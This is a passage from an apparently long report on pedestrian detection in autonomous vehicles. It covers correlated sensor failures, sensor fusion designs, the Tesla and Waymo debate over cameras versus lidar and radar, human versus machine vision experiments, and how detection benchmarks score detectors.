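Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a more general version. If each system fails with a small probability p, and the correlation between their failures is ρ (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always fail together), then

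P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

If each sensor misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, both sensors miss 11 pedestrians per million when the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.01, 101 when it is 0.1, and about 500 when it is 0.5. Once ρ is much larger than each sensor's miss rate (p), adding the second sensor reduces misses by a factor of roughly 1/ρ, regardless of p.

### How often both sensors miss the same person

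Gottschalk and colleagues found that the correlation between errors, ρ, ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 for pairs of neural networks that classified small images of handwritten letters. Using different network designs barely changed the correlation, while training the networks on separate images reduced it from 0.71 to 0.58. If the same held for pedestrians, running a second network on the same camera images would remove only about 40% of the misses. Giving the networks different views of a three-dimensional digit, a simplified version of using different sensors, lowered the correlation further but left the errors far from independent.

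Those experiments involved no real sensors. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering the question in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on nuScenes, a set of recorded street scenes, and noted which of them found each labelled object. Of the pedestrians, 28.4% were found by both detectors, 13.7% by the camera detector alone, 20.8% by the lidar detector alone, and 37.1% by neither.

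The camera detector therefore missed 57.9% of pedestrians and the lidar detector 50.8%. If those misses were independent, the two would have jointly missed 29.4%, so the actual 37.1% implies a correlation of about 0.31. The misses were far from independent, but they were also far from overlapping completely, since the lidar detector found more than a third of the people the camera detector missed. If the same correlation held for much better detectors, each missing 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, they would jointly miss about 1 in 3,200. There is no strong reason to expect that, because the misses that remain in a very good system may have quite different causes.

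The high miss rates come partly from a strict test. A detection counted only if, viewed from above, its box and the true box overlapped by more than 30% of their combined area. For a pedestrian box 0.7 m square, a distance error of 0.4 m fails the test. Some of the people counted as missed by the camera were probably detected but placed slightly too near or too far, an error that rarely affects whether a car can stop in time.

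Distance can cause both detectors to miss a person, because it leaves fewer pixels and fewer lidar points on them. Across all types of object, the share that neither detector found rose from 5.2% within 10 m to 58.3% beyond 50 m. But distance does not fully explain the shared misses, because even within 10 m, both detectors would have missed only 2.9% of objects if their misses were independent.

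Radar and lidar may both miss a pedestrian who is standing still. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the algorithms for both sometimes struggle to separate stationary objects from the background. Detectors trained on the same recordings may also all have trouble detecting people who rarely appear in them, such as someone crouching to pick something up.

Occlusion is the clearest case in which different sensors can miss the same pedestrian, but it doesn't always affect them equally. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, described an example on the podcast Cheeky Pint in March 2026. A Waymo was edging around a stopped bus in San Francisco when it detected a pedestrian on the far side and slowed down. Engineers found that pulses from the lidars around the edge of the car had passed under the bus and returned a faint, noisy trace of the person's moving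 feet. We can't tell how often this happens from one anecdote by the company that built the system, but it suggests that it is too pessimistic to assume every sensor will miss a hidden pedestrian.

Fog is harder to classify. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, argues that camera and lidar errors in fog should be nearly independent because the camera misses objects while the lidar detects ghosts, which are droplet reflections that look like objects. The fog-chamber tests described earlier only partly support this. The lidars also missed real surfaces, especially dark ones, so both sensors could miss a person in dark clothes at the same time.

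If the sensors' errors were independent, the system would also be much easier to test. Mobileye's target was less than one dangerous sensing mistake per billion hours. Testing that directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, while nearly independent subsystems would each need only on the order of 100,000 test examples. But Gottschalk and colleagues show that first establishing that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as the direct test. A developer who claims a joint miss rate of one in many millions is therefore relying on an assumption about shared causes of misses that no one has checked to that precision.

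### The cost in false alarms

The joint miss rates above assume that the car acts when either sensor detects someone. That rule also adds the sensors' false alarms together. If each raises 10 false alarms in 1,000 hours, the car may brake for nothing 20 times. Requiring both sensors to agree removes nearly all of these false alarms, but the car then misses any pedestrian that either sensor misses. It would miss about 2 pedestrians in 1,000, almost twice as many as a car with one sensor.

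The table compares the rules, again with each sensor missing 1 pedestrian in 1,000. The third column includes the shared cause that hides 1 in 10,000 from every sensor. In the last column, false alarms in different sensors are assumed to have separate causes.

| The car acts when | Misses per million, independent | Misses per million, shared cause | False alarms per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
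| Its only sensor detects someone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Either of two sensors does | 1 | 101 | Up to 20 |
| Both of two sensors do | 1,999 | 1,899 | Almost none |
| Any two of three sensors do | 3 | 102 | Almost none |

Mobileye's document proposes the two-of-three vote. If each system misses a pedestrian with probability p, and any two miss together at most c times as often as independence predicts, the vote misses with probability at most 3cp². The same bound applies to false alarms. The vote therefore avoids most of the trade-off between misses and false alarms, but it requires three systems that can each detect a pedestrian alone. Radar may not be able to do so reliably, for the reasons given in earlier sections.

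Designers could bring false alarms under the "either" rule back down to 10 by raising both detectors' thresholds, but this would undo part of the reduction in misses.

### Early, middle and late fusion

All of these rules combine finished yes-or-no decisions, which is a simple form of late fusion. In late fusion, each sensor has a complete detector, and the software merges the resulting lists of objects. Early fusion merges the data before any detector processes it, for example by giving each lidar point the color of the camera pixel in the same direction. In middle fusion, each sensor has its own network, called an encoder, that turns its data into features, which are numbers describing what is at each location. The system then places the features from all sensors on one map, and a shared network detects pedestrians from that map.

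Early and middle fusion can detect a pedestrian from evidence that is too weak for either sensor alone. Suppose the camera's detector gives a dim shape a score of 0.3, the lidar's detector gives a cluster of five points in the same place 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5. Late fusion of yes-or-no decisions discards both. A shared network can learn that two weak signs in one place usually mean a person. Late fusion can recover some of this evidence by combining the scores instead, but it still can't use the pixels and points that produced them.

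When the sensors disagree, a shared network relies on weights that it learned in training. Cao and colleagues object that nobody can inspect these weights before the car is on the road. They added a layer that gives the camera and the lidar a weight in each cell of the map, with the two weights adding up to 1. The weights depend partly on the features and partly on an estimate of each sensor's reliability at that distance, direction and density of lidar points. Engineers can read this estimate directly and check whether it makes sense.

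*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that merging sensor data into a single channel leaves the sensors overlapping but not independent, because mud on the camera can corrupt the whole channel's output. It recommends separate channels, such as one with cameras and one with radar and lidar, each good enough to drive the car. The redundancy calculation, which multiplies two miss rates, fits that design best. A single shared network has only one miss rate for pedestrians, which can be measured only by testing the whole system.

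Calibration drift causes errors in every fusion design. The software must know exactly where each sensor points, and vibration or heat can shift a sensor. If a lidar has turned by 1° relative to the camera, its points on a pedestrian 50 m away fall 0.9 m to one side of her image, which is more than her width. Early fusion may then give her points the color of the road beside her. Middle fusion puts her lidar and camera features in different parts of the map. Late fusion may treat her as two people, or fail to match the detections and reject both if it requires agreement. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that each sensor still appears to work normally, and that giving one of them less weight does not correct the offset. The system needs a monitor that compares the sensors with each other.

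The effect of drift also depends on which sensor moved. *FlowCalib* (2026) turned either the lidar or the camera by 3°, in opposite directions, so that the misalignment between them was the same in both cases. Detection got much worse when the lidar had moved but hardly changed when the camera had. This would make sense if those detectors relied mainly on lidar for position. A misaligned lidar can therefore seriously degrade detection even when the cameras work well.

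Timing errors have a similar effect. If lidar data arrives 0.1 s late and the software does not correct for the delay, a car traveling at 40 mph overestimates its distance to a pedestrian ahead by 1.8 m.

A sensor that fails completely is easier to handle, if the system detects the failure. Possenti and colleagues released a toolkit that simulates such faults, in which a failed camera repeats its last good image and a failed lidar delivers an empty scan. The repeated image is probably more dangerous because it looks normal, but a check on timestamps should reveal it. With late fusion, the other sensor's detector is unaffected. A shared network keeps working only if it was trained on examples with that sensor missing. Either way, the car loses its redundancy for the rest of the trip, so it may have to slow down or pull over.

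Faults can also combine. Possenti and colleagues give the example of a faulty lidar scanner in fog, which would produce shifting blind spots that are hard to tell apart from ordinary changes in the scene. Software designed to detect one fault at a time may not recognize the combination.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla treats disagreement between sensors as a reason to use only one kind. In August 2025, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention" and asked which the car should trust when they disagree with the cameras, as Electrek (2025) reported. He had asked the same question about radar in 2021 and said that vision was much more precise.

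The argument for removing radar is stronger than it may sound, at least for the radar that Tesla removed. *Is camera-only the future of self-driving cars?* (Dickson, 2022) quotes Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, as saying that the cameras had improved until the radar was "starting to contribute noise". Older car radars separate nearby objects poorly, and many can't distinguish an overhead sign from an obstacle in the road. If such a radar's readings conflicted with the cameras' 100 times and the cameras were right 99 times, a car that always followed the radar would respond wrongly 99 times. If the network learned to ignore the radar instead, the radar would add cost with little benefit.

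Cameras capture more information than lidar or radar, and a car needs them to read signs and traffic lights. They also record a pedestrian in much finer detail than lidar does. Mobileye's document, which favors adding lidar and radar, also lists resolution, texture and price as the camera's advantages. Work on camera software improves the car in every scene, while reconciling sensors helps only when they differ. A camera-only system also avoids the problem of lidar or radar drifting out of alignment with the cameras.

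The third part of the case is cost. Musk called lidars "expensive sensors that are unnecessary" in 2019, according to Fortune (2025). A company can put a cheaper set of sensors in every car it sells, and those cars can then supply training data. Dickson describes how Tesla collected a million ten-second videos from customers' cars and had large networks label the objects in them. These networks could move back and forth through each video and use later frames to correct what they had inferred from earlier ones. People made small corrections to the labels, and Tesla trained the network in the car on the result. The process also helped engineers find hundreds of situations in which the networks performed poorly and needed more examples.

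Tesla's fleet is much larger than Waymo's. In March 2026, Dolgov said Waymo had about 3,000 cars, which drove over 4 million driverless miles a week. Roughly 3.2 million Teslas in the US have run FSD at some point, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*. If each of those Teslas covers 150 miles a week, together they drive 480 million miles, about 120 times as many as Waymo's cars. If Waymo's cars encountered a pedestrian in a particular unusual posture or costume once a year, Teslas would encounter one about every three days.

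More training data mainly helps with pedestrians whom the cameras recorded but the software misjudged. With more data, a network can learn to find a faint outline in a noisy image, but it can't recover one from saturated pixels. The car can still be trained to slow down when part of the image has gone white.

In messages quoted by Electrek, Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said he left it out because no such radar existed. Electrek replies that imaging radar is now widely available. The imaging radars described earlier are still much coarser than lidar, so it is uncertain how much they would add. That uncertainty is about the quality of the sensor, however, and Musk's concession is difficult to reconcile with the general claim that sensor contention reduces safety.

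### The replies from Waymo and others

Waymo's system uses middle fusion. Dolgov says an encoder for each sensor feeds one system, which produces a joint estimate, so it does not form a separate picture of the world from each sensor, compare them and choose which one wins.

A car can use probability to resolve a disagreement between its lidar and its camera. Suppose the odds that a pedestrian is in a particular spot are 1 to 1,000 before the car checks, and the lidar returns a pattern 5,000 times more likely with a person there than without. The odds become 5 to 1. The camera then detects nobody. In clear daylight, when the camera would miss only 1% of pedestrians at that distance, this divides the odds by 100, making them 1 to 20, so the lidar pattern is probably a false alarm. If the camera is facing a low sun and would miss 90% of pedestrians, the odds fall only to 4.5 to 1, which is an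 82% chance that someone is there.

Neither sensor automatically overrides the other, and the car can respond in proportion to the probability that a pedestrian is there. If that probability is 20%, slowing from 40 to 30 mph reduces the braking distance from 23 m to 13 m and adds a few seconds to the trip.

Musk's objection still applies to how a system arrives at those percentages. The calculation works only if the software detects that the sun has blinded the camera. If it used the daylight figure, it would reject the lidar's correct detection. Multiplying the evidence this way also assumes that the sensors' errors are independent once the conditions are known. A real system with poorly learned weights could do worse with an extra sensor, although an ideal one could not, because it could ignore the sensor. Only tests can show whether real systems do worse in practice.

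Musk supported his claim by saying that sensor contention was why Waymos could not drive on highways. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel. By February 2026, Waymo's reported driverless miles included trips on a growing network of freeways, so this evidence no longer supports his claim.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that cameras "aren't enough" and that the company's miles make this clear. But Waymo drove those miles with all three kinds of sensor. They show that the combination works, but they aren't direct evidence of how its cars would have done with cameras alone. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports a more relevant finding, that visibility was far worse when Waymo trained its models with one or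 more kinds of sensor removed. Axios gives no figures and doesn't say how much of the difference concerned pedestrians. It also notes that Waymo benefits if regulators adopt its standards.

Dolgov concedes more to the camera-only side than Waymo's post does. In remarks quoted by CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), he called cameras alone "a very reasonable way to go" for roughly matching human performance or building a driver-assistance product. He objects that with weak sensing, safety stops improving too early for a system meant to be much safer than people. This fits the redundancy calculation. As long as software errors cause most of a system's misses, better training reduces the misses quickly. As those errors are fixed, more of the remaining misses involve people whom the cameras barely recorded, and further training does little to reduce these.

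Other developers quoted by Dickson also sided with Waymo. Mo Elshenawy of Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since suspended operations, asked why a developer would leave out a sensor that could help. Iain Whiteside of the software company Five argued that every type of sensor has weaknesses and that a system combining them should account for how uncertain each one's readings are.

### Cost

Cost used to be an easy answer to Elshenawy's question, but it has become a weaker one. Dolgov said in March that a decent car radar now costs tens of dollars, and that the prices of imaging radar and lidar are falling in the same way. He put the cost of Waymo's sixth-generation hardware close to that of an advanced driver-assistance system. Waymo attributes part of the saving to lidar makers' growing sales to ordinary carmakers, which have lowered prices over the past five years. It has also cut costs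 by using fewer, sharper cameras, while keeping both lidar and radar.

Tesla has instead removed sensors, dropping radar in 2021 and the short-range ultrasonic sensors used for parking in 2022. According to Electrek, Tesla engineers reportedly argued for keeping radar because rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes, and Musk overruled them.

Cost also affects the two companies differently. If extra sensors cost $5,000 and a robotaxi drives 200,000 miles over its lifetime, they add 2.5 cents to the cost of each mile, which fares can cover. A company that sells 2 million cars a year would spend $1 billion a year on sensors even if they cost only $500 per car, and many of its buyers would never use the self-driving features.

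## Human and machine vision compared in experiments

Leaving out lidar and radar saves Tesla money, but it makes sense only if cameras are enough. Musk thinks they are, mainly because people drive by sight. In 2021 he wrote that "Humans drive with eyes & biological neural nets" and concluded that cameras and artificial neural nets were the only way to a general solution, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research site. On an earnings call in early 2025, he said that "humans drive without shooting lasers out of their eyes".

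### The argument from human driving

The argument needs four premises:

1. People avoid pedestrians almost entirely by sight.
2. Cameras capture as much useful information as eyes do.
3. Software can extract as much from that information as a brain can.
4. A car that avoids pedestrians as well as people do is safe enough.

Few people dispute that driving is mainly visual. Drivers also hear horns and feel the car move, but deaf people can drive too. The other three premises are more widely disputed.

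Even if all four premises hold, they only show that cameras can be enough. They don't support Musk's claim that cameras are the only way, since a car that also has lidar could work too.

Human driving also cannot show that a car's computer is as capable as a brain. Tesla's reasoning, as Asterisk presents it, depends on the cameras and computing power being "sufficient", and that condition is what needs testing.

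Karpathy made the same argument about distance in TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021), saying that people judge the depth and speed of things around them by sight, so Tesla's network could too. He was largely right about distance, since the single-camera method described earlier located pedestrians to within about a metre on average.

### Eyes and cameras

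Visual acuity is the finest detail a person can make out, measured in arcminutes, or sixtieths of a degree. Normal vision (6/6, or 20/20) is 1 arcminute. Wood, Lacherez and Tyrrell (2014), in *Seeing pedestrians at night*, tested the eyesight of 32 Australian drivers before sending them around a closed road. The 20 younger drivers, aged 18 to 38, could make out details of about 0.63 arcminutes on average, and the 12 older ones, aged 63 to 80, about 0.95. The law required drivers to make out details of 2 arcminutes.

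The example camera from earlier sections, with a focal length of 2,000 pixel widths, has pixels 1.7 arcminutes across. It would meet the licensing standard, but its image is nearly three times coarser than a young driver's view straight ahead. Waymo's newest cameras have 17 megapixels, or about 4,800 pixels across if the image has a 4:3 shape. If the view were 50° wide, each pixel would cover about 0.63 arcminutes, which would match the young drivers' vision if the lens were sharp enough. A camera 1,280 pixels wide with the same view would have pixels of 2.3 arcminutes and fall just short of the licensing standard.

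The table gives approximate figures for other differences. The brightness range for cameras assumes a pixel that holds 10,000 electrons and has about 3 electrons of noise.

| | Driver's eyes | Car cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Area seen in fine detail | 1–2° at a time | The whole image |
| Total field of view | Nearly 200° | 360° with several cameras |
| Brightness range at one moment | 1,000–10,000 to 1 | 3,000 to 1 in one exposure; 300,000 to 1 with a second exposure 100 times shorter |
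| Adjustment to darkness | Seconds after headlight glare; up to half an hour for full adaptation | A few frames |
| Movement | Eyes, head and body | Usually fixed to the car |

Cameras record every direction at once. Drivers see sharply in only a small area, so they shift their gaze about three times a second and can miss a pedestrian while checking a mirror.

A driver can lean forward to see past a parked van, which a fixed camera can't do. But drivers also need to move more, because parts of the car block their view. A windscreen pillar 10 cm wide and 70 cm from the driver's face hides a strip about 1.1 m wide from both eyes 20 m away, enough to conceal a pedestrian. A camera at the top of the windscreen has no pillar in front of it.

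At night, the amount of light collected matters more than sharpness. A young driver's pupil opens to about 7 mm. If the example camera's pixels are 3 micrometres wide, its focal length is 6 mm. An f/1.6 lens of that focal length would have an opening of 3.75 mm, which admits about 29% as much light as the pupil. An image sensor turns a larger share of that light into signal than a retina does, which makes up for at least part of the difference.

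It is therefore reasonable to claim that a good set of cameras is about as good as a pair of eyes, with better coverage. Some cameras now on the road may not be good enough, however.

### Human baselines on street images

Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016), in *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, compared people and software directly by giving both the same images. The images came from the Caltech dataset, 2.5 hours of video recorded from a car in Los Angeles. Experts marked the pedestrians in the 4,024 test images, which they saw singly and in random order. This meant they could not use movement from frame to frame, which most detectors of the time did not use either. When set to find about 95% of the pedestrians, the best detectors made ten times as many errors as the experts.

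Zhang and colleagues then sorted 148 misses by one leading detector. Many involved people who were small in the image or partly hidden. Small pedestrians were often blurred or badly exposed as well, but neither blur nor low contrast predicted a low score, so the team concluded that the problem was too few pixels. The detector also gave low scores to some people seen from the side, perhaps because most people in the training images were walking along the pavement, parallel to the car. This weakness matters because people crossing the road appear from the side.

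Seven years later, *Localized Semantic Feature Mixers for Efficient Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Khan, Nawaz and Dengel, 2023) presented the first detector to beat the human baseline. The detector's average miss rate was 0.87%, compared with 0.88% for people, across nine thresholds ranging from one false alarm per 100 images to one per image. At the dataset's average of 0.32 people per image, the test images contain about 1,300 pedestrians, so the difference is about a tenth of one pedestrian and the result is best treated as a tie.

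The tie with people was a large advance on 2016, but it covers only easier cases. The scenes are in daylight, and the score includes only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. With the example camera, an adult 68 m away would appear 50 pixels tall. People who could watch the whole video decided which figures counted as pedestrians, so a detector gets no credit for finding someone they overlooked.

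The detector's accuracy also depended on training with Caltech images. When Khan and colleagues trained it only on street scenes in and around Germany, its miss rate on Caltech was 11.7%, about 13 times the human figure. A driver from Berlin would presumably not do that much worse in Los Angeles. In *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (2020), Hasan, Liao and colleagues had found the same weakness in earlier detectors and shown that training first on large, varied collections of web images reduced it. The weakness may therefore be smaller for a company with recordings from millions of cars.

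### Distorted and partly hidden objects

A car's software also has to cope with images unlike those it trained on, such as a pedestrian in a strange costume or a street viewed through a wet lens. In 2018, people were far better than networks at recognizing objects in distorted photographs. One reason was that networks relied heavily on texture. Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2019 that networks tended to classify a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin as an elephant, while people tended to see a cat.

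By 2021 the gap had narrowed. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, collected 85,120 judgments from 90 people and released 17 sets of altered images for comparing people with networks. The study included networks trained on up to a billion images. The best networks beat people on most of the sets, although people saw each image only briefly.

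Networks with that much training may simply have seen similar distortions before, since the web is full of blurred and badly compressed photos. To test this, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) created six unusual distortions for *LAION-C*. One rebuilds a photo from many small, unrelated photos, and another covers it with stickers. They gave 19 people 2.5 seconds to view each image and asked them to choose one of 16 categories, such as dog or boat. They also tested 58 vision models. The best models performed about as well as the best people on three distortions and far better on the other three, two of which cover parts of the object. People still did better in a few cases, including photos broken into vertical lines, when the lines were bent most severely.

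Work on occlusion has followed a similar course. *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (2019) found that models that performed comparably to people on fully visible objects could do worse than people when most of the object was hidden. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (2024) found that vision transformers, a newer type of network, were only modestly less accurate than people.

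The best models now match people's accuracy at naming a single object in a still picture, but they tend to get different pictures wrong. Li, Klein and colleagues compared the errors using a measure that equals 1 if a person and a model fail on exactly the same images, and 0 if their errors coincide no more often than chance. The scores ranged from 0 to 0.4. The researchers think the models probably use some cues that people don't, including the background. A detector that relied on the background might do worse with a pedestrian in an unusual place, such as the middle lane of a highway. A car with the same miss rate as a human driver could therefore miss people whom almost any driver would notice.

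In one respect, naming an object is also easier than finding a pedestrian, because someone choosing among 16 categories already knows that the picture contains an object.

### Motion, hidden parts, context and intention

Drivers see a moving scene, and people are very good at recognizing a body from its movement alone. In 1973 the psychologist Gunnar Johansson showed viewers films in which only a few points of light on a person's body were visible. A still frame looked like scattered dots, but once the dots moved, viewers recognized a person walking. Psychologists call this kind of movement biological motion.

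Kumar and Giese (2026), in *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, tested whether people and neural networks can recognise actions from motion alone. They took ordinary videos of five exercises, including push-ups and jumping jacks, and replaced the picture with random noise or scattered dots that moved as the original had, so a single frame revealed almost nothing. The 22 participants had practised only on normal videos, but they named the right exercise 84% of the time with noise and 79% with dots. Guessing would give 20%. A standard video network, MViTv2, scored 100% on the normal videos, slightly better than the people, but only 27% with noise and 21% with dots. Most of the other standard networks did about as badly on the altered videos.

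Kumar and Giese reduced this weakness by building a network with one branch for appearance and another for motion. The motion branch estimates how each part of the image is moving and gives less weight to movement that does not match its surroundings, since neighbouring parts of a body tend to move together. Without training on the altered videos, the network scored 68% with noise and 64% with dots. When the researchers removed the filter for mismatched movement, the score with dots fell to 33%.

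General-purpose models that process both images and text have also done badly with moving dots. In *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (2025), Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues showed six such models eight consecutive frames of a moving dot figure and asked them to choose among three actions. The models were right 34–41% of the time, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, while two human participants averaged 93%. The frames may cover only a fraction of a second, so the models may have had little movement to work with. Newer models seem to be improving. In *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025), an earlier version of Google's Gemini mistook a dot figure for a constellation, while later versions recognized a body. Rotating the picture by 20° still disrupted every model tested.

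None of these networks drives a car. Motion has helped pedestrian detectors less than the human results might suggest. Zhang and colleagues reported that using motion between frames lowered a weak detector's miss rate by 8 percentage points, but a much stronger detector's by only 1. They thought larger gains would require designers to rework how detectors use motion.

People can also mentally complete a partly hidden object, an ability that appears in infancy. The LAION-C results suggest that the best models can identify objects from fragments at least as well as people can, though perhaps by different means. Finding partly hidden people in a street is harder. One version of Khan and colleagues' detector missed 1.0% of mostly visible pedestrians on Caltech but 19.5% of those who were 20–65% visible. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022) found that seven detectors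 got much worse once more than half of a person was hidden.

Drivers use context to judge where to expect someone. A ball rolling into the road suggests that a child may follow, and feet visible under a van suggest that a person may step out. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argue in *VLPD* that detectors need context too, because small or heavily hidden pedestrians look too unusual to recognize from their pixels alone. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, adding context lowered the miss rates of weaker detectors by about 5 points but barely changed those of the strongest. That context came from detecting pedestrians in groups, which is much simpler than inferring from a ball that a child may follow.

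Standard detection tests barely measure that kind of inference. An image with a ball and no visible child contains no pedestrian for a system to detect. The usual Caltech scores leave out anyone who is less than 20% visible, which excludes a person showing only their feet and ankles, about a tenth of their height.

Drivers also judge what a person intends to do, for example from a glance at the traffic or a step toward the kerb. Kadambi and colleagues included questions about the purpose of the dots' movements, and the models did poorly across the benchmark. But the dots showed everyday actions such as dancing and sweeping, so the results are only weak evidence about whether a model can tell that a pedestrian is about to cross.

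### How late people recognize pedestrians at night

Software that matched people in all these abilities might still not be good enough in the dark. *Making Nighttime Pedestrians Safer Using Innovative Clothing Designs* reports that the risk of fatal pedestrian injury after dark is 2.9 times the daytime level on lit streets and 7.9 times on unlit ones. Wood and colleagues cite crash analyses that link the higher risk to poor visibility rather than to tiredness or alcohol.

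Experiments show how late people notice pedestrians at night. In *Pedestrian Conspicuity at Night*, 120 participants rode along a residential route and pressed a button when they noticed a pedestrian at the roadside. The pedestrians wore black clothing, either plain or with reflective material in one of four arrangements, all with the same reflective area. The table lists the average distances at which participants responded. It also gives the highest speed from which a car could stop within that distance on a dry road if the brakes took hold 0.5 s or 1.5 s after the response.

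| Clothing | Response distance | Highest speed, 0.5 s | Highest speed, 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black with reflective vest | 23.8 m | 34 mph | 24 mph |
| Black | 30.6 m | 39 mph | 28 mph |
| Reflectors on the joints, standing | 63.2 m | 59 mph | 47 mph |
| Reflectors on the ankles, walking | 88.9 m | 71 mph | 59 mph |
| Reflectors on the joints, walking | 113.5 m | 82 mph | 69 mph |

The difference between the vest and plain black was not statistically significant. Ordinary drivers would probably do worse than these participants, who knew they were looking for pedestrians and did not have to drive.

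Reflectors on the joints help because they make biological motion visible, so drivers recognize a pedestrian from farther away when the pedestrian is walking. Tyrrell, Wood and colleagues found in *Seeing Pedestrians at Night: The Benefits of Biological Motion are Robust to Clutter* that the benefit remains when the scene contains other points of light. But not every experiment has found an advantage over a vest.

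The drivers in Wood and colleagues' study did much better, recognizing pedestrians from an average of 190 m away with low-beam headlights. But the pedestrians always wore reflective material and stood at the end of a 400 m straight. Younger drivers recognized them from 252 m and older drivers from 129 m, although the older group's average eyesight was slightly better than 6/6.

Once the researchers accounted for age, acuity no longer predicted how far away a driver recognized a pedestrian, but sensitivity to motion did. In the laboratory test, younger drivers could detect dots shifting by about 0.10 arcminutes, or a sixteenth of a pixel in the example camera. A camera's pixel count may likewise poorly predict how well a system detects people at night.

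Attention also affects how far away drivers recognize pedestrians. On some laps in Wood and colleagues' experiment, drivers had to add pairs of numbers. They recognized pedestrians at 190 m on average when the numbers appeared on a dashboard screen, compared with 219 m when they heard the numbers.

A computer has a clear advantage over human drivers because it never looks away from the road. Khan and colleagues' detector took 0.09 s to process a Caltech image, even on an old graphics card. A camera-only car could therefore be safer than human drivers without seeing any better than they do. This is probably the best reply to the objection that human performance is too low a standard.

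Faster reactions help less when the pedestrian comes into view late. When the pedestrian wears black, cutting the reaction time from 1.5 s to 0.5 s raises the highest safe speed from 28 to 39 mph, which is still below the speed limit on many unlit roads. To drive faster than that safely, a car must detect the pedestrian from more than 30 m away, which a system that only matched human vision could not reliably do.

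A camera-only system might still see better in the dark than people do. By the earlier calculation, an image taken from 50 m away can contain enough light from a dark coat for a good detector to find the person wearing it. But people often fail to see a pedestrian in these conditions, so human driving is not evidence that software can. The older lidar described above should register very dark clothing at about the same distance.

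The Caltech comparison used only daytime images, so it can't show whether detectors outperform people at night. Khan and colleagues left night scenes to future work.

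## Tests of detectors on recorded street scenes

Researchers also can't use the Caltech images to compare cameras with lidar and radar, or to test any of these sensors in bad weather. They use recordings from several kinds of sensor at once instead. Annotators, often with help from software, label the position of each pedestrian and vehicle, and a program compares a detector's output with these labels.

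Most of the results below come from three datasets of recorded street scenes. nuScenes contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, a lidar and five radars. The Waymo Open Dataset has 1,150 scenes with camera and lidar data. K-Radar has about 35,000 frames of camera, lidar and 4D radar data in seven kinds of weather.

### How a test scores a detector

The simplest tests are two-dimensional (2D). An annotator draws a rectangle around each pedestrian in an image, and the detector draws its own. The intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two rectangles share divided by the total area they cover. A detection usually counts only if the IoU is at least 0.5. In the earlier example, the woman 50 m away is 68 pixels tall and 20 pixels wide in the image. If the detector's rectangle is the right size but 5 pixels too far left, the IoU is 15/25, or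 0.6, and the detection counts. If it is 7 pixels too far left, the IoU is 13/27, or 0.48, and the result is scored as both a miss and a false alarm.

The Caltech benchmark measures a detector's miss rate at fixed rates of false alarms per image, all of them far too high for a self-driving car. Even the lowest, one false alarm per 100 images, would produce 360 false alarms an hour at ten frames a second.

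The other three datasets use average precision (AP), which covers every threshold at once. Precision is the share of detections that are correct. Suppose a recording contains five pedestrians and the detector makes six detections, ranked here from most to least confident.

| Rank | Detection | Pedestrians found so far | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pedestrian | 1 of 5 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 2 | Pedestrian | 2 of 5 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
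| 3 | False alarm | 2 of 5 | |
| 4 | Pedestrian | 3 of 5 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | False alarm | 3 of 5 | |
| 6 | Pedestrian | 4 of 5 | 4/6 = 0.67 |

AP is the mean of the precision values for the five pedestrians, with zero for the one the detector never found. Here it is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0)/5 = 0.68, which papers usually write as 68. Datasets differ in how they smooth these values, but the principle is the same.

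The result is 68 whether the missed pedestrian is on a distant pavement or stepping out 15 m in front of the car. Larger tests have the same problem. If 20 of 1,000 pedestrians are in the dark and in the car's path, a detector can miss all 20 and still find 98% of the pedestrians. The main nuScenes score, mean average precision (mAP), is also an average over ten types of object, so a 10-point improvement on pedestrians raises it by only 1 point.

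A three-dimensional (3D) test also requires the detector to give the pedestrian's real-world position correctly in metres. The Waymo test requires a 3D overlap of 0.5 for pedestrians and 0.7 for vehicles, according to *Scene Reconstruction as Mapping Priors for 3D Detection* (2026). If a pedestrian's box is 0.7 m square and otherwise perfect, it fails the test when its position is off by more than 23 cm. A box for a car 4.5 m long can be off by up to 79 cm lengthwise.

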